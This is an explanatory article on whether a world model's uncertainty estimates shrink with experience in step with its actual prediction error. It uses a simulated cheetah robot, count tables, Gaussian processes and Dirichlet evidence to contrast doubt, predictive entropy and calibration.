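# Does a world model's uncertainty fall with experience in step with its real prediction error?

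## What does it mean for a world model to be uncertain about its predictions?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. An agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) can use one to try out a course of action without carrying it out. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Some people now apply the term to large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, though others dispute that use. The narrower meaning, from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and reward), requires the model to take actions as input.

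A convenient example is the cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of benchmark control problems. The cheetah moves only within a vertical plane. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), 17 numbers describe its positions and velocities, and six numbers make up an action. In the running task, the reward grows with forward speed, up to 10 metres per second.

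Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave their agent PlaNet only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of those 17 numbers. Each image holds 12,288 colour values, most of them irrelevant to running. The model therefore starts with an encoder, a network that compresses the images so far into a latent state, the internal description from which the model makes its predictions. The encoder needs earlier images as well as the latest one, because a single image shows where the legs are but not how fast they are moving. A transition network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and another network predicts the reward.

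The transition network can then take that predicted state and another action, and predict the state after it. Repeating this without new observations produces an imagined rollout, whose depth is the number of imagined steps since the last real observation. The first step starts from what the camera recorded, but each later step starts from the model's previous prediction, so any error in the ninth prediction carries into the tenth.

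At every step, PlaNet uses rollouts to score thousands of candidate action sequences by their predicted reward. It chooses an action based on the best of them, then searches again when the next image arrives. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes PlaNet's successor, DreamerV3, which uses rollouts for training instead. Its actor (the network that picks actions) and critic (the network that estimates how much reward a state will lead to) both learn from imagined rollouts of about 16 steps.

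### Comparing an imagined future with the real one

After the cheetah has galloped for about a second, we can save the simulator's state and have the encoder turn the images so far into a latent state. We then run the same sequence of actions from that moment in both the simulator and the world model. The prediction error at depth *k* is the measured difference between the *k*-th imagined outcome and the *k*-th real one. This gives a curve with one value for each depth.

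Both runs must use the same actions. If the agent chose new actions during the rollout in response to imagined images, the two cheetahs would soon behave differently, and the gap between them would reflect both the model's errors and the differences in behaviour. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave DreamerV3 five images of a four-legged robot and the full list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames with no further images.

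The same comparison is possible on a physical robot, with a recording in place of the simulator. *Rollback* (2026) takes the recorded actions from eight failed attempts at a block-extraction task, replays each sequence five times in a world model, and compares the results with the real footage. Each sequence is repeated because a model that samples its predictions rarely produces the same future twice. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much a predicted future can differ from the actual one. They gave the same action sequence to a simulated walking figure and to a world model of it. The imagined walker fell over while the simulated one kept walking, and the pixel error between the two futures grew almost fivefold.

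*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) measures prediction error in the body's physical state instead of in pixels. This choice can change how accurate a prediction appears. A cheetah imagined half a stride out of step differs from the real one in many pixels, even if its speed, and hence its reward, is nearly right.

To see the effect of experience, researchers can repeat the comparison at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Wen and colleagues did this with the cheetah. They had the model predict the same 24 steps at six checkpoints, from 48,000 to 180,000 simulator steps into training, and compared each prediction with what had happened.

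### Ignorance and chance

An uncertainty estimate is a number available before the outcome, when the prediction error is still unknown. It may be high because the model has limited experience, or because the outcome is random given what the model can observe. More data could remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two guesses between head and tail. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy, however many tosses they have watched. Someone who has never learned Swahili may be equally unsure whether the word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but they can remove that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

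The cheetah can illustrate both cases. Early in training, the model may have seen plenty of running but almost no footage of the robot kicking on its back. Its uncertainty about where such a kick leads is epistemic, and a few hundred kicks would reduce it. Now suppose the simulator also has random gusts of wind that the camera cannot see. The model can learn how strong the gusts usually are, but however many it experiences, it cannot predict which way the next one will blow.

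That definition depends on what the model can observe. A model that sees only one still image at a time cannot tell whether a leg is swinging forward or back, and more single images would not help. If it sees the last few images together, this uncertainty largely disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes of data that become separable once the learner receives a second feature. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

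A network too small to represent a foot striking the ground will mispredict footfalls however many it has seen. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about the right type of model as epistemic, because a better model could in principle remove it. More data of the same kind would not, so an uncertainty estimate that fell as the data grew would end up too low for footfalls.

### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

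The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the spread of a single prediction. A model like DreamerV3 outputs probabilities over possible next latent states, and predictive entropy measures how spread out they are. Random gusts of wind and missing experience can both widen the distribution, so high entropy could come from either. A network can also give a narrow distribution for a combination of scene and action that was not in its training data.

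Disagreement is the spread between the predictions of several models trained on the same task. Berger and colleagues, for instance, train five predictors of the next latent state and measure how far their predicted distributions diverge. The five should agree more closely where they have more training data, though models with a common design can also share a mistake.

Evidence is a model's estimate of how much experience supports a prediction, and it is kept separate from the prediction itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or very unsure of an estimate of 20 per cent for lack of data. Wen and colleagues build this separation into a world model and convert the evidence, S, into a doubt value that is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows.

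### Falling, ranking and matching

People who call an uncertainty estimate good may mean any of three things:

- It falls with data: as the agent gathers experience, the estimate goes down.
- It ranks predictions by their error: those with a higher estimate turn out to have larger errors, whatever the scale.
- Its size matches the size of the error. This property is calibration: if the stated uncertainty is 5 centimetres, errors should typically be about that large.

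Each needs its own test, because an estimate can pass one and fail the others. The invented numbers below are for a cheetah model at an early and a late checkpoint. Each estimate is the likely error in the torso's imagined position, in centimetres, and the actual error, measured against the simulator, is beside it.

| Imagined moment | Estimate, early | Error, early | Estimate, late | Error, late |
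|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gallop | 12 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard landing | 10 | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Stumble | 8 | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 3 | 10 |

Every uncertainty estimate fell between the checkpoints, and so did every error. But the estimates are in exactly the reverse order of the errors. The model is most confident about the stumble, where it is most wrong, and least confident about the gallop, which it predicts well. Training also made the model more overconfident, even as it became more accurate. The average error was twice the average estimate at the early checkpoint and more than three times at the late one.

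If only the late estimates changed, to 1, 3 and 6, they would rank the three moments correctly but all be too small by a factor of three, which a single multiplication would fix. If all three were 10 instead, their average would equal the average error, so a check that compared only averages would pass them, although they contain no information about which prediction to distrust. Requiring only that uncertainty fall with more data is a very weak test. A formula that divided 1,000 by the number of training steps would pass it at every checkpoint without using any observations of the cheetah.

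In practice, a world model's uncertainty can rank its errors well but get their size wrong. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the disagreement among five predictors in a published world model of a four-legged robot. At a hundred imagined steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of +0.90, where +1 would mean identical order. But on the model's released checkpoint, the error fell within one stated standard deviation only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated bell curve. The data come from ten 20-second episodes of one robot with one gait, so the figures may not apply to other robots. One released checkpoint is also not enough to determine whether the disagreement fell during training.

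Doubt runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit, while prediction error is measured in pixels or centimetres. We can check directly whether doubt falls with experience and whether it is higher for predictions with larger errors. But to test whether its size matches the error, we first need a rule that converts a doubt of, say, 0.2 into an expected error.

### What an unflagged error costs

Prediction errors do more harm when an agent chooses among imagined rollouts than when people only watch them, because the agent tends to choose rollouts that the model has overrated. Suppose a thousand candidate action sequences would all earn the cheetah about the same reward in reality, but the model misjudges each of them at random. The sequence with the highest predicted reward is then almost certainly one that the model has overrated. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes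 this as one of two ways that prediction errors lead to unsafe decisions. The other is that errors accumulate over a rollout. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from its camera. The internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it.

An agent that searches, like PlaNet, gets a new image after each step and can revise its plan. An agent that learns from imagined experience can pick up biases from the model's errors. Wang and colleagues note that it can retain these biases in use, when it may no longer consult the model. In that case, the model's uncertainty estimate can only provide a warning during training.

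Designers already rely on such warnings. The robot model that Singh tested comes from a method that subtracts the disagreement from the imagined reward, which steers the learner away from uncertain futures. The size of the disagreement therefore matters, not only its ranking. If the disagreement were too small by the same factor everywhere, the designer could correct it by increasing the penalty's weight. But when the factor grows with depth, no single weight is right for every step, and the deepest steps are penalized too little.

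How well a model's uncertainty matches its error also depends on which predictions are checked. Researchers usually measure uncertainty on held-out data that resemble the training data, but an agent seeks out states where its model predicts high reward, which may look quite different. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that this feedback can make ordinary calibration fail, and recommends checking confidence again whenever the agent's behaviour has changed. In the cheetah task, PlaNet takes random actions in the first episodes and uses its own planner in later ones, so an uncertainty estimate that matched the model's errors while the cheetah flailed on the spot may be badly off once it runs.

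## Should uncertainty fall as experience grows, and how fast?

If a world model is simple enough to write out as a table, we can calculate exactly how fast its uncertainty should fall. The table has one row for each combination of a state and an action, which records how often each next state has followed. Wen and colleagues use such a table as the ideal case for their doubt value. In this case, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new data arrive, determines how fast the doubt shrinks.

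### Counting visits

Suppose the next state can fall into one of *K* classes. Before any data arrive, the row contains a prior (a starting belief) worth *W* observations, spread evenly over the classes. Each visit adds one to the class that occurred. After *N* visits the row adds up to *W* + *N*, and doubt is the prior's share of that total:

u = W / (W + N)

With the usual *W* = 2, doubt is 2/2 = 1 before the first visit, 2/10 = 0.2 after eight visits and 2/200 = 0.01 after 198. The first eight visits remove 0.8 of the doubt, and the next 190 remove only 0.19. Once *N* is much larger than *W*, doubling the visits roughly halves the doubt.

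The figure of 198 comes from DreamerV3, which mixes a 1 per cent share of the uniform distribution into every prediction so that no outcome has zero probability. Wen and colleagues point out that this is the same as a fixed doubt of 0.01. A standard DreamerV3 therefore treats every prediction as if 198 visits supported it, even when the agent has never tried that action in that state.

Each row in the table is updated only by visits to its own combination of state and action. The cheetah may have lain on its back a thousand times and kicked hard while upright a thousand times. If it has never kicked hard while on its back, the row for that combination has *N* = 0 and its uncertainty is still 1. A measure that scored the state and the action separately would rate both as familiar, even though the cheetah has never tried them together.

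This strictness makes the table impractical for a real robot. Dividing each of the cheetah's 17 state numbers and six action numbers into ten intervals would give 10²³ rows, and almost all of them would stay empty. A practical model has to share experience between similar rows, and whether a neural network can also learn to count is a separate question.

Within the table, doubt does convert into an expected error. Take a row with eight visits, six of which led to class A, two to class B and none to class C. With *W* = 2, the predicted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Wen and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities is

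(1 − sum of the squared predicted probabilities) × u / (W + u)

which here is 0.48 × 0.2/2.2, or 0.044. If the same prediction rested on 198 visits, the result would be 0.0024, about eighteen times smaller. For large *N* the squared error falls like 1/*N*, so the typical error falls like 1/√*N*, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many visits.

That expectation holds under the model's own belief, so it is only as good as the prior and the table. It also leaves out error due to chance. If a certain kick overturns the cheetah 70 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts the likelier outcome will still be wrong on about 30 per cent of those kicks, even after its uncertainty about that probability has fallen almost to 0.

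### One surprise can raise the variance

The formula for *u* uses the number of visits but not their outcomes, so uncertainty falls with every visit. By contrast, the variance of a Bayesian belief can rise as well as fall.

Suppose a row describes a jump with only two outcomes, the cheetah landing on its feet or falling. With *W* = 2, the prior counts as one landing and one fall. After eight landings and no falls, the belief about the probability of landing is a Beta(9,1) distribution, whose two numbers are the prior counts plus the observed counts. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is 0.0082.

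If the next jump ends in a fall, the belief becomes Beta(9,2) and the variance rises by half, from 0.0082 to 0.0124. The earlier data fitted a robot that almost always lands, but after a fall a wider range of landing probabilities is plausible. If the next jump ends in a landing, the belief becomes Beta(10,1) and the variance drops to 0.0069. The model gives a landing a probability of 0.9, so the expected variance after one more jump is 0.9 × 0.0069 + 0.1 × 0.0124, or about 0.0074, which is lower than the current variance.

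The expected variance can never be higher than the current one, because of the law of total variance:

current variance = expected variance after the next observation + variance of the updated mean

The updated mean will be either 0.909 or 0.818, with a variance of 0.00074. Adding the expected variance after the observation, 0.00744, gives the original variance of 0.00818. Since the variance of the updated mean cannot be negative, an observation never raises the variance on average.

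"On average" here means weighting each outcome by the probability the model forecasts for it. If the cheetah really falls on 40 per cent of these jumps, and the eight landings were luck, the average variance after the next jump is 0.0091, which is higher than before. This increase is appropriate because the model's uncertainty was too low. But the variance cannot keep rising indefinitely, because with this prior it is at most 1/(4(*N* + 3)) after *N* jumps, whatever their outcomes. That limit is 0.023 after eight jumps and 0.0012 after 198.

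A rise in variance between two checkpoints therefore does not prove a fault. Doubt and variance can even move in opposite directions after the same event. The fall that raised the variance by half lowered the doubt from 0.20 to 0.18.

### What theorists mean by a calibrated model

States such as the cheetah's are continuous, so the robot almost never visits exactly the same one twice. Theorists often use a Gaussian process instead of a table. This is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. Suppose the variance starts at 1 everywhere and each observation carries noise of variance *s*². After *n* visits to one input, the variance there is *s*²/(*s*² + *n*), which is the count formula with *s*² in place of *W*. At another input, whose value has correlation *ρ* with the first, the variance is

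1 − ρ² × n / (n + s²)

If *ρ* is 0.9, visits to the first input lower the variance at the other towards 0.19 but no further. If *ρ* is 0, it stays at 1, as it would in a separate row of the table. The kernel therefore determines how far the variance falls at inputs the model has not visited, and a kernel that overstates the correlations makes it fall too far.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the fact that a Gaussian process's posterior variance depends on where the observations were made, not on the observed values. With a fixed kernel, the variance therefore falls by the same amount whether the data confirm the model's predictions or contradict them.

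Proofs about model-based reinforcement learning need something that ties this falling variance to the actual error. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, call a model calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds for every state *s*, every action *a* and every episode *t* at once:

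|f(s, a) − μₜ(s, a)| ≤ βₜ × σₜ(s, a)

Here *f* is the true next state before any noise, *μ* is the predicted one, *σ* is the model's stated standard deviation for its epistemic uncertainty, and *β* is a multiplier that may grow over time. The inequality applies separately to each number in the state.

This condition is weaker than requiring the stated uncertainty to match the size of the error, because it only sets an upper limit on the error. A model with a stated standard deviation of 5 centimetres passes if its errors are all 1 millimetre, and with a multiplier of 7 it also passes if they are all 35 centimetres. The condition also covers only one-step predictions, which Curi and colleagues consider a practical advantage because their planner builds longer rollouts from the one-step intervals.

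The multiplier can be large even under ideal conditions. Srinivas and colleagues studied a simpler problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an input and receives a noisy reward. Their method, GP-UCB, picks the input with the highest value of predicted reward plus a multiple of the stated standard deviation. If the reward function comes from the assumed Gaussian process, their formula for a thousand possible inputs and 90 per cent confidence gives a multiplier of 4.4 in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. The multiplier is this large because the guarantee covers every input in every round, so by the thousandth round it has to allow for the worst of a million errors. In simulations of that size, the algorithm did better when they divided *β*, the square of the multiplier, by five.

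### How fast the stated variance must fall

Information gain is the amount by which a set of observations reduces the entropy of the belief about the unknown function. For a Gaussian process, Srinivas and colleagues show that the gain from *T* observations is

½ × the sum of log(1 + σ²/s²)

where each *σ*² is the stated variance at an input just before the algorithm observes it. Observing an input with high variance therefore brings in a lot of information. But there is only so much to learn about a smooth function, so the algorithm cannot keep finding inputs with high variance. If the variance starts at no more than 1, the stated variances at the *T* observed inputs add up to at most 2*γ*/log(1 + 1/*s*²), where *γ* is the largest information gain that any *T* inputs could give.

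How fast *γ* grows depends on the kernel. For linear functions of *d* inputs, Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than *d* log *T*. The average stated variance then falls about as fast as (log *T*)/*T*, which is close to the 1/*N* in the table. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, the bound is (log *T*)^(d+1). This also becomes negligible relative to *T* eventually, but it can take a very long time. The cheetah has 23 inputs, counting states and actions, and (log *T*)²⁴ does not drop below *T* until *T* is about 10⁴⁹, ignoring constant factors. The real variances could fall far sooner, because the bound covers the worst case, but the bound is not useful for predicting when they will fall for a robot of this kind.

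The guarantee also gets looser when less is known about the function. Srinivas and colleagues prove a version that requires only a known limit on the function's roughness, as measured by the kernel. The function need not come from the assumed Gaussian process. In that version, the multiplier for a 90 per cent guarantee in the thousandth round is more than 480, even if *γ* is only 1.

Curi and colleagues brought this reasoning to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called H-UCRL, which plans as if the most favourable dynamics within the model's intervals were true. They bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, using the largest possible sum of stated variances. Their theorem assumes:

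- The true dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple. The same goes for the model's predictions, its stated standard deviations, the policy and the reward.
- The noise is independent from step to step and rarely large.
- The model is calibrated in the sense of the inequality above.

Long episodes weaken the result, because the bound contains the multiplier raised to the power of the episode's length. A multiplier of 7 over ten steps contributes a factor of about 282 million. Curi and colleagues prove that the sum of variances grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but their proof covers only Gaussian processes, and they write that no such proof is possible for models in general. They note that neural networks are "not calibrated in general", although recalibration can make them meet the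 condition.

A bound on the variances at visited inputs doesn't cover unvisited ones. An agent that only practises running forwards may remain uncertain about running backwards. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with OPAX, an algorithm that ignores the task's reward and looks for policies that visit the most uncertain states and actions. The analysis assumes a Gaussian process model, true dynamics of limited roughness, and independent Gaussian noise. For linear and squared exponential kernels, the model's uncertainty then goes to zero at every state and action the agent can reach within an episode. The bound on the variance shrinks roughly like 1/√*N* over *N* episodes, apart from the factors for the multiplier and the information gain. Halving it therefore takes four times as many episodes, whereas halving the variance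 in the table takes only twice as many visits to a row.

They tested the prediction on a simulated pendulum, with both Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks. Over ten random seeds, the models' highest uncertainty among the reachable states and actions fell faster with active exploration than with random actions. The test did not measure prediction error, so the evidence that the error also fell is indirect. In separate control tasks, including the cheetah running forwards and backwards, agents that planned with actively trained models did much better than those that planned with models trained on random exploration.

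Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured uncertainty and prediction error in a network that estimates distances in single photographs, rather than in a world model. They trained the network on a quarter, half and all of a 400-image dataset, and estimated epistemic uncertainty from the spread of 50 predictions, each made with a different random part of the network switched off.

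| Share of training data | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Typical (RMS) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 7.73 | 0.51 | 5.76 |
| Half | 4.38 | 0.52 | 4.62 |
| All | 2.78 | 0.49 | 3.87 |

With four times the data, the epistemic variance fell by a factor of 2.8, short of the factor of four that a 1/*N* rule would give. The aleatoric variance hardly changed, as it should. The error also fell, but more slowly than the epistemic standard deviation (the square root of the variance). It was 2.1 times the standard deviation with a quarter of the data and 2.3 times with all of it, so the network became slightly more overconfident as it became more accurate.

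Kendall and Gal also applied the networks to a second dataset, of indoor scenes, without training on any of its images. As the original training set grew, the epistemic variance on the indoor images fell from 15.0 to 4.87. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since cues to distance can carry over from one kind of scene to another, but they don't report the error on the indoor images, so we can't tell how much. In a similar test with a network that labels the objects in street scenes, the variance on indoor images rose slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0118.

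### Narrowing around the best wrong answer

Uncertainty can keep shrinking after error has stopped falling if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. Berk showed in 1966 that Bayesian learning can still settle on the parameters whose predictions come closest to the truth. In 2012 Kleijn and van der Vaart worked out the shape of the resulting belief. It approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting parameter, according to the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022). With *N* independent observations, the curve's width typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, as it would if the model were right.

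*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the main conditions: the log-likelihood must behave like that of a bell curve near the best fit, and the belief must concentrate there at a matching rate. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the usual smoothness conditions with a requirement that the log-likelihood be concave, so that it has no separate peaks. A straight-line fit under Gaussian noise has a concave log-likelihood, but a deep network generally does not.

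The problem is easy to calculate for a model that can fit only straight lines. Suppose the true curve is y = x² for *x* between 0 and 1, and each observation has noise of standard deviation 0.1. With data spread evenly over the interval, the best line is y = x − 1/6. At *x* = 1 the line's height is 0.833 and the curve's is 1, so the line is 0.167 too low however much data there is. If the model starts with a flat prior over lines and is given the correct noise level, its posterior variance for the line's height at *x* = 1 is about 4 × 0.01/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations.

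| Observations | Stated standard deviation at x = 1 | Error of the best line | Error ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.167 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.167 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.167 | 833 |

The uncertainty falls at exactly the expected rate, but the model becomes more overconfident with every observation. The uncertainty is also an unreliable guide to where the error is larger. The model's standard deviation is largest at the two ends, where the error is also largest. But at *x* = 0.21, where the line crosses the curve and the error is almost zero, the standard deviation is 1.4 times as large as at the midpoint, where the error is 0.083.

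For the theorists' inequality to cover this error, the multiplier would have to grow from 8 to 833. The multiplier would grow as fast as the standard deviation shrinks, so the interval would never get narrower than 0.167. A proof that assumes a calibrated model with a slowly growing multiplier therefore rules out this problem by assumption.

If the model also had to estimate the noise, it would count the line's poor fit as extra noise and estimate a standard deviation of about 0.125 instead of 0.1. Its total uncertainty would then match the typical size of its errors across the whole interval. But counting the poor fit as noise would be wrong, because a curved model could remove that error. The line's prediction at *x* = 1 would also still be too low every time.

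Even a table of counts can be misspecified. Suppose a gust of wind that the camera cannot detect lasts for a hundred steps, and the cheetah visits the same row at every step. The count formula gives a doubt of 2/102, or about 0.02, because it treats the hundred observations as independent. But they all come from the same gust, so they amount to only one independent observation of the wind.

### When the environment changes

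The count formula also assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose a row records that opening a certain door has succeeded 198 times out of 198, and then somebody locks the door. The model still predicts success with a probability of 0.995 and a doubt of 0.01. With *W* = 2, failure becomes the likelier prediction only after 199 consecutive failures, and by then the doubt has fallen to about 0.005. The standard deviation of the believed success rate does rise, from 0.005 to 0.025 by the 198th failure, but this is still far too small for the error, because the model then puts the rate at 0.5 when the true rate is 0.

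Wen and colleagues' method for combining a prediction with a new observation has the same property, because it adds the evidence from both. The earlier row had six, two and no outcomes in its three classes, and a doubt of 0.2. An observation carrying four units of evidence for class A would lower the doubt to 0.14, and so would one carrying four units for class C, which had never occurred.

Doubt can still help detect a change that produces unfamiliar inputs. Wen and colleagues trained four kinds of world model in a simulated maze, then opened a door that had been sealed during training. They scored each measure by how often it was higher for a random view of the newly opened room than for a random familiar view, with 0.5 as chance. Doubt scored between 0.77 and 0.96, and the predictive entropy of the standard models scored between 0.31 and 0.75. In a separate test, doubt also rose when they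 repainted the walls of a room. Both changes were visible in the camera images. If one of the cheetah's motors lost half its strength overnight, the first images and actions of the morning would look the same as the day before, so we would not expect a measure based on past experience of them to rise.

One remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old experience. If each new visit to a row first shrinks the existing counts by 1 per cent, their total can never exceed 100. The locked door would then become the more likely prediction after 62 failures instead of 199. But doubt could never fall below about 0.02, even if the door stayed unlocked forever.

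## How does evidence differ from predictive entropy?

In a table of counts, doubt depends only on how often the agent has tried an action in a state. Predictive entropy depends only on the probabilities that the model predicts. For *K* possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

and its unit is the bit. The term −log₂ p measures the surprise at an outcome that had probability p. It is 1 bit for an even chance and 3 bits for one chance in eight. Entropy is the average surprise the model expects. It is 0 if one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ *K* when all the outcomes are equally likely.

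A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit. So does a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet, if the model gives heads and tails the same probability because it has no data.

### One prediction, many amounts of evidence

A model can distinguish those two coins only if it represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The usual choice for *K* classes is a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from it is a list of *K* probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes it is a Beta distribution, such as the Beta(9,1) in the cheetah-jump example.

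A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number *α* for each class. In the version that Wen and colleagues use, *α* is the evidence for the class plus *W*/*K*, an equal share of the prior's weight *W* among the *K* classes. The proportions between these numbers determine the distribution's mean, which is the prediction. Their total is *W* + *S*, where *S* is the total evidence, and it determines how closely draws from the distribution cluster around the mean.

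The earlier row has six, two and no outcomes in classes A, B and C. A prior of *W* = 2 adds 0.67 to each count, giving 6.67, 2.67 and 0.67. Dividing each by their total of 10 gives the prediction (0.67, 0.27, 0.07), in which class C's probability comes entirely from the prior.

Multiplying all three numbers by 2 or 20 leaves their proportions unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. But the evidence rises from 8 to 18 or 198, respectively.

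| Evidence | Doubt | Predictive entropy (bits) | Standard deviation of A's probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.14 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 198 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.0024 |

The expected squared error, again calculated under the model's own belief, falls by a factor of eighteen while the entropy stays at 1.16 bits.

Wen and colleagues prove that any prediction that gives every class some probability fits a range of evidence totals. Multiplying the prediction by any large enough total produces a Dirichlet distribution with that prediction as its mean. Entropy, the highest probability, the variance and anything else computed from the prediction alone are the same across that range, so no formula can recover the evidence from them.

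A training loss that only compares the prediction with the outcome has the same limitation. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that many Dirichlets give the same predicted probabilities, so such a loss cannot favour one over another. Training a network to output its evidence therefore requires an additional term in the loss.

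The prediction does set an upper limit on the doubt, because the prior alone gives every class a probability of *u*/*K*. If the least likely of three classes has a probability of 0.067, the doubt cannot exceed 0.2. The limit is less informative when there are many classes. DreamerV3 describes each part of its latent state with 32 classes, and at a doubt of 0.2, one of them could still have a probability of 0.81. A prediction can therefore be fairly sharp even when there is some doubt.

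### Four combinations

Entropy and evidence can each be high or low, and all four combinations occur:

| | Much evidence | Little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | A fair coin tossed ten thousand times: 1 bit, doubt 0.0002 | A bent coin that nobody has tossed: 1 bit, doubt 1 |
| **Low entropy** | A door that has opened on all 198 attempts: 0.05 bits, doubt 0.01 | A sharp prediction for a scene and an action that the agent has never tried together |

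Ten thousand more tosses would hardly change the prediction for the fair coin, but they could move the prediction for the bent coin almost anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that explored wherever predictive entropy was highest could keep tossing the fair coin forever.

A table of counts never produces the combination in the bottom right corner, since it gives every class the same probability until the first visit. A neural network can produce it, because it uses the same weights for every prediction, including those for pairs that were not in its data. Wen and colleagues show an example in which the model's prediction for such a pair was as sharp as for a familiar one, so the doubt distinguished the two cases but the entropy did not. A sharp prediction for an untried pair may still be right, because networks often generalize well, but its low entropy doesn't show whether experience supports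 the prediction.

### Why entropy can rise as a model learns

The cheetah landed its first eight jumps by luck, because 40 per cent of its jumps end in a fall in the long run. After those eight, the model predicts a landing with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the doubt is 0.2. After 198 jumps, 119 of them landings, it predicts a landing with a probability of 0.6. The entropy has risen to 0.97 bits, while the doubt has fallen to 0.01.

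The model has improved, because its prediction now matches how often the robot falls. If the outcome is random, entropy should settle at the level of that randomness, which may mean rising. Requiring entropy to fall with experience would penalize a model for learning that a jump is risky. Wen and colleagues recorded a rise in entropy while their cheetah model trained, even as its epistemic uncertainty and its error fell.

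Entropy over latent classes can also rise for a reason unrelated to chance, when the encoder learns during training to distinguish two situations that it used to put in the same class. If class A in the earlier example split into two equally likely halves, the entropy would rise from 1.16 to 1.83 bits, although the robot would be no harder to predict. The doubt would stay at 0.2, because the number of visits would not change.

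### Splitting entropy into two parts

Many researchers keep entropy as the measure of total uncertainty and divide it into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A single predicted distribution is not enough for this. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns all the entropy of such a prediction to aleatoric uncertainty and none to epistemic, because the prediction leaves no room for doubt about the distribution itself. The split requires either several models or a belief such as a Dirichlet:

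entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning. The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, as it is how much we would expect to learn about which model is right from seeing the outcome.

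Suppose two models each predict the cheetah's chance of landing a jump, and both models are equally credible.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Both rows have the same average prediction, and therefore the same entropy of one bit. All of that entropy counts as chance when the models agree. When they disagree, each model gives one outcome a fairly high probability, and slightly more than half of the entropy comes from uncertainty about which model is right.

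For a Dirichlet, the average covers all the probability lists it could produce. If the prediction stays at (0.67, 0.27, 0.07), the mutual information falls from 0.12 bits at an evidence of 8 to 0.07 at 18 and 0.007 at 198. The entropy of the prediction does not change with evidence.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but dispute what its parts mean. One of their examples is a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a yes-or-no outcome. This is the untossed coin, with *W* = 2 and a doubt of 1. The split attributes 0.72 bits to chance and only 0.28 to lack of knowledge, although the learner has no data.

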